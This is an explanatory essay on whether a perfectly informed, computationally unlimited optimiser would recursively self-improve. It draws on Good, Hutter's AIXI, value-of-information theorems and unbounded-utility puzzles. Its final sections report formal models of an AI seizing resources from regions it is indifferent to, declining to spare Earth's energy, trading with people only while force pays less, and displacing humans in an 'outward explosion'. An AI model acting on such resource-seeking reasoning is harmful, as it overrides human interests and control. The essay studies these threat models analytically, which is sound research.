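# Does a perfectly informed optimiser with unlimited computation produce fast recursive self-improvement?

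## What are a perfectly informed optimiser and an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which a machine designs a machine better than itself, that machine designs a better one still, and ability rises faster and faster until it is far beyond its starting level. An optimiser is a system that picks whichever available action or plan scores highest on a fixed utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. A perfectly informed optimiser with unlimited computation knows its world completely and can work out any consequence of what it knows without using time or resources. If more ability brings faster improvement, such an optimiser might improve itself fastest of all, or it might not improve itself at all. There is no canonical paper on this exact question, but an answer can draw on decision theory, the mathematics of ideal agents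 and recent models of AI progress.

### Good's argument and the loop inside it

The argument for an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and declined to guess what principles they would use.

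Good spelled out only one turn of the loop. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), makes the rest explicit: one AI system builds a second, which builds a third, and each is better than the last at AI research as well as at other things. Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for this loop, in which each version of a system makes a better version that is also better at making improvements. (Ord uses the term more loosely, so that it also covers projects where people still do nearly all the work, and ones where the gains soon fizzle out.)

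Most criticism has been of the word "unquestionably". A machine can be a better designer than its makers without setting off an explosion. Suppose it improves on itself by 10 per cent, its successor manages 5 per cent, the next 2.5, and so on. Every version is better than the last, but the total improvement levels off at about 21 per cent. An explosion requires gains that sustain themselves. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) calls this the question of returns on cognitive reinvestment. He quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who supplies the missing premise in his "proportionality thesis", which holds that a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design.

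Yudkowsky illustrates the point with the first nuclear pile, built in Chicago in 1942, while warning that he intends no argument by analogy. Each neutron in the pile led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long because the reaction depended on the small share of neutrons that emerge late. If the promptly released neutrons had multiplied at 1.0006 by themselves, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Whether a loop grows is therefore a separate question from how fast it grows. The speed depends heavily on the generation time, the time needed to go round the loop once, which is central to the growth equations Ord works out.

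"Takeoff" speed is also measured in clock time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "takeoff" for the rise from roughly human-level machine intelligence to something radically beyond it. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his 2014 book, sets out his three classes: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Weeks fall between the fast and moderate classes, but they can be counted as fast because the contrast that matters is with years. Bostrom also defines a "crossover", the point after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one. The guide's author laid out Bostrom's reasoning in ten numbered steps and was not convinced. The author thought the most disputable step was the inference from vigorous progress before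 the crossover to either explosive growth or an imminent crossover.

### The optimiser

For the optimiser itself, the cleanest definition is the one that Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives for an agent in a world it already knows. Agent and world take turns. At each step the agent acts and the world responds, and after $m$ steps, the horizon, the run is over. A policy is a rule that says what to do after every possible history of observations; Joel Veness and colleagues, in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), write it simply as a function from histories to actions. Let $\mu$ stand for the rules of the world, which give the probability of each response to each action, and let $U(h)$ be the utility of a complete history $h$. The expected utility of a policy $\pi$ is then

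$$V^{\pi} = \sum_{h} \mu(h \mid \pi)\, U(h)$$

and the optimiser follows a policy for which this number is highest. Hutter's own $U$ is a sum of rewards that the agent receives along the way. A utility function that scores what happens in the world, whether or not anyone hands out a reward for it, goes slightly beyond his definition. Since a perfectly informed optimiser can see the whole state of its world, the calculation stays the same.

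That calculation runs backwards. Start with the histories that are one action short of the end, find the best available action for each, and note its expected utility. Those figures then serve as the scores for the histories one action shorter still, and so on back to the beginning:

$$V^{*}(h) = \max_{a} \sum_{o} \mu(o \mid h, a)\, V^{*}(hao)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $o$ is the world's response, $hao$ is the history with both added, and $V^{*}(h) = U(h)$ at the horizon. The value at the start is the optimal value, which is the highest expected utility that any policy can reach in a given world from a given starting point. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter define it the same way in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), and call a policy optimal if it attains that value after every history. The optimal value is unique, even if several policies attain it. Because the calculation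 includes distant consequences, the optimiser is not greedy. Hutter notes that a greedy agent, which maximises only its next reward, would play chess very badly because the reward comes at the end of the game.

The finite horizon guarantees that a best policy exists. With finitely many actions, responses and steps, there are finitely many policies, so one of them must be best, whereas the total over an endless run may not converge. The number of policies can still be enormous. In a toy world with two actions, two possible responses and ten steps, a policy must specify an action in 1,023 different situations, which makes $2^{1023}$ policies, a 308-digit number. Working backwards avoids listing them all but still has to cover about a million complete histories, and each further step multiplies that by four. Unlimited computation means that the optimiser can do these calculations however large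 they become.

"Perfectly informed" can mean that the optimiser knows the outcome of every plan. Hutter begins with this case. The world is a deterministic program, the agent has a copy of it, and the agent can find the best policy by running through every possible behaviour beforehand. Hutter remarks that the unrealistic assumption of a completely known world has "trivialized everything". Because the optimiser can predict everything it will see, its policy is just a plan, meaning a fixed list of actions, and there are only 1,024 possible plans in the toy world.

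On a weaker reading of "perfectly informed", the world may contain real chance, and the optimiser knows only the exact probabilities of chance events because there is nothing more to know in advance. It still has to observe how each event turns out, but it never learns anything new about the rules by doing so.

A bet on a coin toss illustrates the difference. A correct guess wins one unit and a wrong guess loses one. If the optimiser knows how the coin will land, its optimal value is 1. If it knows only that the coin is fair and must bet before the toss, the optimal value is 0. If it can instead pay a tenth of a unit to look at the coin after it lands and then bet, the optimal value is 0.9, and the optimiser works out the policy "look, then bet on what you see" before the toss. It plays perfectly in all three cases, but the amount it can expect to win depends on the information available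 to it.

One caution applies to the weaker reading. Hutter points out that the same $\mu$ can describe a world that is really chancy or a deterministic world about which the agent has only partial information, and the formula is identical either way. So the probabilities have to be the world's own and not a measure of what the optimiser has missed. Otherwise any gambler with coherent beliefs would count as perfectly informed. (Whether anything could know this much about a world that contains it is a further problem, and a serious one.)

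### Two kinds of ignorance

Empirical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that you can learn only by observing the world. For example, if someone tosses a coin and covers it with a hand, you have to look at the coin to find out which side is up, however long you think about it.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from what you know. For example, the definition of pi determines its millionth digit, but most people don't know what that digit is. To find out, they would need to do a calculation rather than observe more of the world.

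Perfect information removes empirical uncertainty, except about truly random events, which the weaker reading allows. Unlimited computation removes logical uncertainty, at least wherever a computation can supply the answer. An agent can have either without the other. Hutter observes that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because even defining the driving problem properly is a challenge. There are therefore four cases: both, perfect information alone, unlimited computation alone, and neither.

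| | Knows its world | Must learn about its world |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computation | The perfectly informed optimiser | AIXI |
| Limited computation | A chess program given the rules | People and present AI systems |

The chess program has the rules and the current position, which together determine whether White can force a win. It cannot search far enough to compute the answer, so faster hardware or a better search algorithm would help, but more facts about chess would not.

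AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, has unlimited computation but does not know which world it is in. It assumes only that some computer program generates the world's responses. At each step it discards every program that conflicts with what it has seen, weights the rest by length, and takes the action with the highest weighted total of future reward. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much, and simple worlds dominate the sum. AIXI would have to learn the rules of chess from experience, as Hutter described in his first account of it, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*.

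AIXI comes close to the informed optimiser in its predictions, which converge on the true probabilities for the history it actually experiences, but it may not earn as much reward. Hutter shows that no universal agent of this kind is guaranteed to eventually match, in every environment, the average reward of an agent that knew the true environment from the start, because an early mistake may be irreversible. Leike and Hutter note in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that anyone who knew the true environment would choose the agent that is optimal for it, whereas AIXI is optimal for a weighted mixture of all the candidate environments. AIXI is also uncomputable, so real machines can only run approximations to it.

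People and present AI systems have both kinds of uncertainty, in proportions that vary with the task. In mathematics they are in nearly the same position as the chess program, because the axioms already determine what anyone can prove from them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists among recent AI achievements a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. The proof took a great deal of computation but no new measurements of fluids. In medicine or war, most of what matters can only be learned by observing the world.

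### Three things that might explode

Writers do not always have the same quantity in mind when they describe an intelligence explosion. It could be the quality of decisions, which for an optimiser means how close the expected utility of its policy comes to the optimal value. It could be the speed of thought, meaning how much thinking of a given quality gets done in an hour. Or it could be the size of the effects, meaning how different the world ends up from how it would otherwise have been.

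*Superintelligence 5*, another guide from the same reading group, distinguishes quality from speed with the example of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Adding thinkers also differs somewhat from speeding them up. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would be only a little quicker than one. Both changes get more thinking done per hour, but neither necessarily makes any single thought better.

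Ord notes that much recent work on the "intelligence explosion" models computational efficiency, which determines how much AI labour a fixed stock of chips can supply. He would call the result an efficiency explosion, or more exactly a labour explosion. It may still be a useful lower bound, since developers could use some of the extra labour to make the systems more intelligent, but nobody has modelled the resulting rise in intelligence.

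Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten more years of that growth would multiply it by ten billion. For every AI instance that can run today, there could then be more instances than there are people alive. They also argue that today's cognitive work would become cheap and abundant even if the best models stopped getting better, which would be an explosion in the quantity of thinking but not its quality.

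How much a system changes the world is a separate question from whether it is a perfectly informed optimiser or undergoes an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky cites the economist Robin Hanson's model of an economy staffed by software copies of human brains, whose output doubles in a matter of months although nobody in it is smarter than an existing human. He insists that this is a different thesis from Good's. The Chicago pile, a nuclear reactor, multiplied its neutrons without any thought. Conversely, an optimiser whose utility function scores the world highest when left alone would make flawless decisions and change nothing. Even when a goal calls for large effects, great ability doesn't guarantee them. Genewein and colleagues caution that a system far beyond human level might not be able to cure ageing or build a shell of solar collectors around a star.

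Good's argument is about the quality of a machine's decisions, because his machine is a better designer. But many of the worries about a fast takeoff come from its effects, since people would have no time to respond if the world changed in days. Showing that the quality of decisions has a ceiling would therefore not show that the world is safe from sudden change.

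## Does an optimiser that already has the best plan have anything to improve?

If a best plan exists, a perfectly informed optimiser with unlimited computation already follows it, and no machine it could build would get a better result. The proof is short and needs only the standard definitions of a policy and of optimal value. Its application to self-improvement is an inference from those definitions.

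### Why no successor can do better

Suppose that at some point the optimiser builds a successor and hands control to it. However the successor works inside, its behaviour comes down to choosing an action after each history of observations. A single rule can therefore describe the whole run: up to the handover, do what the optimiser does, including the work of building the successor, and from then on do what the successor does. This rule, $\pi'$, gives an action for every possible history, so it is a policy like any other. Since the optimal value is the maximum over all policies, it follows that

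$$V^{\pi'} \le \max_{\pi} V^{\pi} = V^{*}$$

and the optimiser can get $V^{*}$ without building anything.

Even if each successor builds another for a thousand generations, the behaviour of the whole chain is still a single policy, a rule from histories to actions, so it cannot beat the best policy. A successor that chooses at random follows a mixture of policies, and its expected score is an average of theirs, which cannot exceed the highest. The successor also cannot outperform the optimiser if performance is measured only from the handover, or from any other point, because the optimiser's backward calculation finds the best continuation after every history.

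"Better" here means a higher expected score on the optimiser's own utility function. A successor with an easier goal might score very well on that goal, but the optimiser would still judge it by the original function. The proof also leaves open whether the optimiser would rewrite itself without improving, since a rewrite that uses no resources and has no effect would leave its score unchanged.

Several assumptions are doing the work:

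| Assumption | What could happen without it | Question that relaxes it |
|---|---|---|
| The optimiser knows its world | A successor could have better information | What does ignorance of the world add, and what does it slow down? |
| Computation is free | A faster successor could find a policy that the optimiser missed | What changes when computation is limited? |
| An optimiser can know a world that contains it | The case might be incoherent | Can an optimiser know everything about a world that contains it? |
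| The world responds to actions and not to the program behind them | Two programs that behave identically could get different results | What does it do when it can rewrite itself? |
| The successor has no powers to act that the optimiser could not get | The successor could carry out plans that were never open to the optimiser | Could it still change the world very quickly? |

The assumption about powers needs to rule out only those that the optimiser could never obtain, because only those would give the successor an advantage. If the optimiser could build a factory in five steps, for example, it already compares policies that build the factory and use it.

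Unlimited computation matters because a limited machine can follow only the policies that its programs can carry out in time. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* discusses a standard for such machines called bounded optimality, which a machine meets by running the best program its architecture can run. A new architecture can run new programs, so its best program may perform better.

The proof also works only if a best plan exists. A finite world always has one, but some infinite worlds do not, and these are the most serious difficulty for the argument.

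### An example with two doors

One of two doors hides a prize worth 10 and the other hides nothing. Studying the doors before choosing costs 1 and always reveals where the prize is. An agent with no idea which door is right gets 5 on average by guessing and 9 by studying first, so studying is worth 4 to it. An agent that already knows where the prize is gets 10 by opening the right door immediately and would get 9 if it studied first.

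Studying could mean looking through a keyhole, doing a long calculation whose answer determines the door, or spending 1 on a cleverer machine that will make the choice. In each case the ignorant agent goes from 5 to 9 and the informed agent from 10 to 9. The informed agent was already going to open the door that the cleverer machine would choose.

Between these extremes, the benefit of studying falls as the agent becomes surer. An agent that is 80 per cent sure which door is right expects 8 from choosing that door immediately, so it gains 1 by studying first. At 90 per cent it gains nothing by studying, and above that it does better to choose without studying.

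### What information and thought are worth

In 1967, two years after his paper on the ultraintelligent machine, I. J. Good proved a general theorem that applies to the ignorant agent in this example. He showed that if an agent can make a free observation before it acts, its expected utility from observing first is never lower than from acting at once, and is sometimes higher.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. For each act $j$ and each possible result $k$ of the observation, let $f(j,k)$ be the probability of that result multiplied by the expected utility of the act given the result. An agent that acts without looking has to pick one act for all results, so it gets the largest of the sums. An agent that looks can pick the best act for each result, so it gets the sum of the largest:

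$$\sum_{k} \max_{j} f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_{j} \sum_{k} f(j,k)$$

The left side cannot be smaller, because an agent that chooses separately for each result can make the same choice every time. In the two-door case, each result has a probability of one half and means that a different door is worth 10. Each result therefore adds 5 to the expected value for an agent that looks first, giving 10 in total, while an agent that sticks to one door expects only 5. Looking is worth 5 if it is free, and 4 after the fee of 1.

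Torsell notes that the two sides are equal when the same act is best whatever the result. Skyrms notes in *The Value of Knowledge* that the gain is also zero when the agent is already certain what the result will be. An optimiser that knows the outcome of every plan is certain of every result. If its world contains real chance, it may still gain by waiting to see how a coin lands, but its optimal policy already includes waiting.

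Torsell finds earlier versions of Good's argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by L. J. Savage. Skyrms points out that the theorem assumes that an observation does not disturb what the agent cares about. Lighting a match to check that it is dry breaks this assumption, because it uses up the match. He also shows that the theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which values an act partly for what it indicates about the world and not only for what it causes. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that the theorem may be false, and *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls its conclusion "clearly false". These disputes are about whether an agent can ever be right to refuse free information. They do not help the case for self-improvement, which would require an observation to benefit an agent that already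 knows the result.

Thinking is valuable in much the same way as observing. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) explains that a computation has value only through the actions it changes. Skyrms extends Good's theorem to an agent that receives no new observations and only thinks. The main condition is that the agent's current probabilities equal the average of those it expects to end up with, so it cannot predict which way its opinion will move. Thinking is then useful only if its result is uncertain beforehand.

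Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, put a limit on how much thinking is worthwhile. Their agent chooses among options with uncertain utilities $U_i$, and before choosing it can run any number of computations at a cost of $c$ each. If it decides optimally when to stop, the expected number of computations $N$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[N] \;\le\; \frac{1}{c}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i U_i\big] - \max_i \mathbb{E}[U_i]\Big)$$

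The bracket is the value of perfect information, which is the utility the agent would expect if it could learn all the utilities before choosing, minus the utility it expects from choosing now. For the ignorant agent at the doors, this is 10 − 5, so with a cost of 1 the limit is five computations on average, though the agent needs only one. For the informed agent it is 10 − 10, so the limit is zero. The number of computations can't be negative, so an average of zero means that the agent never runs any.

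For agents that still have something to learn, the limit applies only to the average amount of computation. Hay and colleagues give an example in which an agent that stops optimally has a small chance of computing for arbitrarily long. Their formula also requires computation to have a cost. If it had none, another calculation would be harmless to the optimiser but still have no value. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) states the general rule that an agent should stop thinking and act when no computation is worth more than its cost.

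### Hutter's worlds with a ceiling

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, applies the idea of a ceiling to the intelligence explosion by imagining a world that consists only of games of tic-tac-toe. The game has optimal strategies, and no player can behave more intelligently in that world than by following one of them. There would be no intelligence explosion there, however fast the computers became.

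Chess also has an optimal strategy, but finding it takes more search than real programs can do, so they can get closer to perfect play without reaching it. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

He then supposes that chess programs improve steadily, on a scale where perfect play counts as 1. At time $t$ the best program has intelligence $I = t$, so play becomes perfect at time 1 without an explosion. If intelligence were measured as $1/(1-I)$ instead, the same programs playing the same games would score 100 at $I = 0.99$ and 1,000 at $I = 0.999$, and the score would go to infinity as $t$ approached 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program at $t + 0.001$ is only a tiny bit more intelligent than one at $t$.

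Changing the scale cannot produce a program that plays better than the best one. But Hutter acknowledges that a small difference on the scale may have large consequences. In a society of nearly perfect agents, a tiny advantage might decide which one survives. This matters less for the perfectly informed optimiser, because its utility function scores the final result. If a slightly better move would avert a disaster that scores badly, the optimal policy already includes that move.

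For the real world, Hutter uses a measure of intelligence he developed with Shane Legg. It runs from 0 to 1 and averages an agent's performance over all the environments it might face, giving more weight to simpler ones. AIXI has the highest possible score. Hutter says that this upper limit, taken at face value, would make an intelligence explosion impossible, but he concludes that intelligence is "not necessarily" bounded. He adds that nobody knows where humans are on the scale. If they are far below the top, improvement towards it could look like an explosion to any human observer. He doubts that people are already near-optimal but cannot rule it out. A ceiling therefore prevents explosive improvement only for systems that are already close to it.

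Hutter also distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, which is a rapid increase in computational resources. He quotes an early argument by Yudkowsky that starts from computers doubling in speed every two years. Once AIs as capable as humans do the research, the next doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the doubling after that takes one year, the next six months, and so on. If nothing intervened, speed would double infinitely many times within four years.

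Whether anything becomes more intelligent depends on what speeds up. If an agent and its surroundings accelerate together, their interaction stays the same, and the agent could not notice the change without an outside clock. If only the agent accelerates, it has more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions, although there may be a limit to how much it can do with limited information. If only the surroundings accelerate, the agent gets more information for each action but has less time to think about it. Hutter says that agents at the ceiling can differ only in their speed and available information. The perfectly informed optimiser cannot improve in either, since it lacks no information and its thinking takes no time.

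### Do richer worlds have no ceiling?

One reply is that the real world is much richer than chess, so a machine that kept improving might find kinds of action that nobody had thought of. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) describes this as a common objection to arguments that intelligence is bounded, and answers it with a model in which some discoveries make others possible. An agent that aims for those discoveries makes them earlier, so at any given time it has more options than an agent that explores at random. In the model this amounts to recursive self-improvement, but its speed is limited in each round.

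The perfectly informed optimiser already knows about every discovery that would open up new options. If inventing a new material would make new machines possible, it knows this and has already compared policies that include inventing the material with policies that don't. In a world with more such possibilities, it has more policies to choose from, and the best one may have a much higher value, but the policy it chooses is still the best available.

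The answer depends on whether the score has an upper limit. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) works out both cases for AI agents that repeatedly revise their own code, with the algebra verified in the proof-checking language Lean. If quality cannot rise above some ceiling $B$, total gains cannot exceed the distance from the starting quality to $B$, so the gains must shrink towards zero. If every round instead adds at least some fixed positive amount, quality eventually passes any ceiling. With a ceiling of 10, for example, a system that starts at 5 can gain 1 per round for at most five rounds, and a system that starts at 10 cannot improve. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) also distinguishes the claim that a system is "recursively self-improving" from the claim that it is "unboundedly self-improving".

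Bobadilla-Suarez et al. also prove that running several agents and picking the best answer can match the best single agent's maximum performance but not exceed it. A perfectly informed optimiser would therefore not make better decisions by consulting copies of itself, though the copies might help it carry out the work.

In many rich worlds, including some that never end, there is a limit to how much utility any policy can achieve. Suppose each step of an endless run brings at most 1 unit of utility and counts for 90 per cent as much as the step before. No policy can then total more than 10 units, and if there are finitely many states and actions, some policy is best. An optimal policy can exist even when utility is unbounded. *Dynamic Optimal Choice When Rewards are Unbounded Below* (2019) proves this, under certain conditions, for rewards that can be arbitrarily bad.

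### Worlds with no best plan

The argument has a problem when every option has a better alternative. *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options* describes a game in which you name a whole number and receive that much utility, plus compensation for any time or effort spent naming it. A larger number would always have been better, so there is no optimal policy.

There can be no best choice even when utility is bounded. In another version from the same post, you name a number $r$ greater than zero and receive $1 - r$, so you can never get more than 1. Naming $r/2$ would always have been better. The problem is an infinite set of options whose scores have no maximum.

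Chance events can have the same effect. In an example from *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018), the agent in effect picks a whole number $n$ and receives either $n$ units or just 1. If the probability of the larger prize is, say, $1/n$, the expected prize is $2 - 1/n$. This is 1.9 for $n = 10$ and 1.99 for $n = 100$, and it approaches 2 as $n$ grows but never reaches it.

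Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes another version, a puzzle by the philosopher John Pollock about waiting. EverBetter Wine improves forever, so there is no best day to open the bottle, and an owner who always waits because tomorrow would be better never drinks it. Skyrms describes a similar problem for an agent that gathers free information whenever it can. If the information never runs out and the agent can always postpone its decision, it never acts.

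In such worlds, the proof that no successor can do better fails as it stands, because no policy attains the optimal value. That value is only a supremum, the lowest number that no policy exceeds, and it may be infinite. Since there is no highest-scoring policy to follow, the question of what a utility maximiser would do has no answer, as *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality* points out. According to *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options*, even a being that could compute things no ordinary computer can could not solve this problem.

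If the supremum is finite, most of the argument still holds. For any positive margin, some policy comes within that margin of the supremum, so the successors of a system that follows it can gain no more than that margin. In the $1 - r$ game, if a system names a billionth, all later versions together have less than a billionth of a unit left to gain.

If the supremum is infinite, there is no such limit. Each successor can then score higher than the last without being more capable. For example, if the score is the number a system names, a system that names a million scores less than a successor that names a billion, which scores less than the next one, and so on without end. The original system knew all the numbers and could have named a billion itself, so the successor scores higher only because it makes a different choice.

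Philosophers of religion have debated a similar case. In Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder's *The Real Problem of No Best World*, an all-powerful and all-knowing being, Jove, must create one world from an endless series, each better than the last, and picks number 777 at random. Thor, who has the same powers, picks number 888. William Rowe holds that someone could be morally better than Jove, which the Howard-Snyders deny. Langtry argues in *God and Infinite Hierarchies of Creatable Worlds* that such a chooser should settle for a world that is good enough, and that having more reason to choose one world over another does not make choosing it more rational. The argument that a better result doesn't imply a better chooser is even stronger for ability than for goodness or rationality, because Jove and Thor have exactly the same powers.

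A machine with limited computation, by contrast, can specify numbers only up to some largest one. A machine with more memory can therefore do better in the number game, and there is always a better machine to build. When there is no highest possible score, limited machines can keep improving forever, though not necessarily quickly.

Ruling out unbounded utility as irrational would not remove all of these cases, because the $1 - r$ game would remain. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2004) also argues, from a set of puzzles about infinite decisions, that reasonable utility functions may be unbounded. Limiting the options is a more reliable way to ensure that a best plan exists. With finitely many distinct actions and a fixed deadline, an optimiser that can foresee every outcome has a best plan even if its utility function is unbounded. Without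 a deadline, it could face the same problem as the owner of the wine.

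## Could it still change the world very quickly?

An optimiser that already follows the best plan has no use for a better successor, but it could still look like the fastest takeoff conceivable, because it is as capable as it can ever be from the moment someone switches it on. On this view, the limit case is a perfect example of a fast takeoff rather than an objection to one.

### One step is not a loop

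The optimiser's arrival is certainly sudden, but it reveals nothing about self-improvement. The speed of a self-improvement loop depends on how much each round adds and how long each round takes. Here there are no rounds, because we assume the machine starts at full ability.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives two reasons to doubt that the premise only skips ahead to where the self-improvement loop would have ended anyway. Ord points out that an explosion might level off well below the limits of intelligence, and he warns against modelling the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. He also notes that even an optimal reasoner would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. So a loop that reached perfect reasoning would still not produce the perfectly informed optimiser, which also knows every fact about its world.

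If you are worried about danger rather than mechanism, this settles less than it seems to. People facing such a machine would have had no warning and no weaker versions to practise on, and it would hardly matter to them how the machine got its ability. The premise assumes such an arrival, so it can't show that one is likely. It also leaves open how quickly a system of great but fixed ability could change the world, a question that applies to machines far below the ceiling too.

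### Why the best plan may include taking resources

The optimiser's best plan may include gathering energy, building machines and making copies of them. Its effects would then grow without its decisions getting any better, just as a perfect chess player who turns a pawn into a queen can do more on the board without becoming a better player.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model this in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. MIRI, the research institute that Soares then directed, traces the idea in its announcement *New paper* (2015) to Steve Omohundro, who argued that AI agents with almost any goal would acquire resources because resources are useful for almost anything. The agent in the model is very close to the perfectly informed optimiser. Benson-Tilsen and Soares remark that assuming a system can maximise expected utility more or less means assuming it is omniscient.

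Their world consists of separate regions, each in one of finitely many states. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region, and that action and the region's current state determine its next state. The agent also divides a stock of resources among the regions, and the resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there. An action may use up resources, preserve them or produce new ones. Resources include energy and matter, as well as a technology that turns one material into another, or a spacecraft the agent needs to affect a distant region. One action, HALT, needs no resources and ends every strategy.

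A strategy is a full list of actions and allocations, and it is feasible if the agent has each resource by the time it needs it. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states,

$$U(s) = \sum_{i} U_i(s_i)$$

and the agent follows the feasible strategy with the highest total. Regions affect one another only through the resources that the agent takes from one and spends in another.

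An agent is indifferent to region $i$ if $U_i$ is the same whatever state the region is in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that the agent still won't leave such a region alone if it offers what they call a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that yields new resources and permanently uses up none. Their example is building solar panels, which eventually return the energy used to make them.

Let $u$ be the best result the agent can get in the other regions without any extra resources. The main theorem has three conditions:

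1. The agent can carry out the cheap lunch with resources that its strategy $b$ for the other regions leaves free.
2. The cheap lunch supplies everything that $b$ needs, in time for each step.
3. The result of $b$ in the other regions is better than $u$.

Every optimal strategy then takes resources from region $i$. The proof takes only a few lines. A strategy that gathers nothing there can get at most $u$ elsewhere, while the combination of the cheap lunch and $b$ gets more, and the region itself counts the same either way. (If the extra resources would not improve the result, a weaker theorem still applies: where a cheap lunch fits alongside an optimal strategy, at least one optimal strategy takes the resources.)

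The result also holds if the agent cares about the region a little. Let $\Delta u_i$ be the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states. The agent still takes resources from it if

$$U(b) > u + \Delta u_i$$

### An example with eight bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a "Bit Universe", in which every region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into a useless X. It can also spend one unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. At each step, it can burn at most one bit and flip at most one bit in each region.

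Suppose there are two regions, A and B, of four bits each. The agent gets 1 unit of utility for every 1 in region A and none from region B. It starts with no energy.

| After step | Region A | Region B | Energy in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1000 | 0110 | 0 |
| 1 | 1000 | X110 | 1 |
| 2 | 1100 | XX10 | 1 |
| 3 | 1110 | XXX0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1111 | XXX0 | 0 |

If the agent left B alone, it would have to burn bits in A for energy, and the best it could do would be 2. By burning three bits in B it gets 4, so every optimal strategy takes something from B.

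Now suppose each 1 in B is worth a quarter of a unit. B's state can then make a difference of at most 1, and since 4 is greater than 2 + 1, the agent still takes resources from B. If each is worth three quarters, the difference can be as much as 3 and the theorem no longer applies. The agent still burns three of B's bits, because the energy from each one makes a 1 in A, which is worth more than a 1 in B. If a 1 in B were worth more than a 1 in A, the agent would burn bits in A to fill B with 1s.

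Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent, whatever its values, doesn't leave a region alone. That is true in the Bit Universe, where utility always comes from counting 1s, but the condition for taking resources would fail for an agent with a strong enough preference for keeping a region exactly as it is. Their warning is about agents without such a preference. They argue that the presence of more energy elsewhere in the solar system isn't enough reason to expect the agent to spare the Earth's, because it could take both. Each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day, and you would have to show that collecting it takes more resources than it yields. In their model, the agent trades with people only while trading brings in more than taking by force.

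The mathematics is simple, as the paper acknowledges, but its relevance to real machines is less certain. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* lists the result among several attempts to prove that artificial agents are likely to seek power. A commenter on the forum post *I was surprised that the instrumental convergence hypothesis had been proven* asks how sensitive the result is to changes in the toy model. In one respect, this is less of a concern for the perfectly informed optimiser, because the model's least realistic assumption, perfect maximisation, is true of it by definition.

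### Hardware for acting and hardware for thinking

Benson-Tilsen and Soares recall the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's speculation that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build supercomputers for the search. A perfectly informed optimiser with unlimited computation would never do this, because it already has all the computation it needs to find the proof. At most, it would need materials to record the proof. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that the incentive to acquire computing power may apply only to agents with limited rationality.

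The optimiser might still build a great many chips, even though they wouldn't improve its plan, because machines need them to act. A robot needs electronics to control its arm. A probe several light years away can't wait years for instructions, so it has to carry them. In a deterministic world these could be just a list of timed movements, but in a world with real chance they would have to include a rule for responding to events on the spot. Neither requires the probe to be intelligent. The optimiser might also make chips to sell, or because its utility function happens to increase with the number of computers.

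Hutter describes an "outward explosion", in which more and more matter becomes computers, none more efficient than the first. From outside, this would be hard to tell from fast recursive self-improvement. Hutter expects the people outside to lose the competition for resources and eventually to have nowhere to flee.

### What sets the pace

The Bit Universe shows what the optimiser would do but not how fast. The utility function scores only the final state, so an agent that took a thousand steps would do as well as one that took four. An optimiser has a reason to hurry if its goal favours early results, if it faces a deadline, or if resources go to waste while it waits. Even then, it can't fill region A in fewer than four steps. It knows the whole plan before the first step, but it must burn something for energy before it can make the three flips in A, at one per step.

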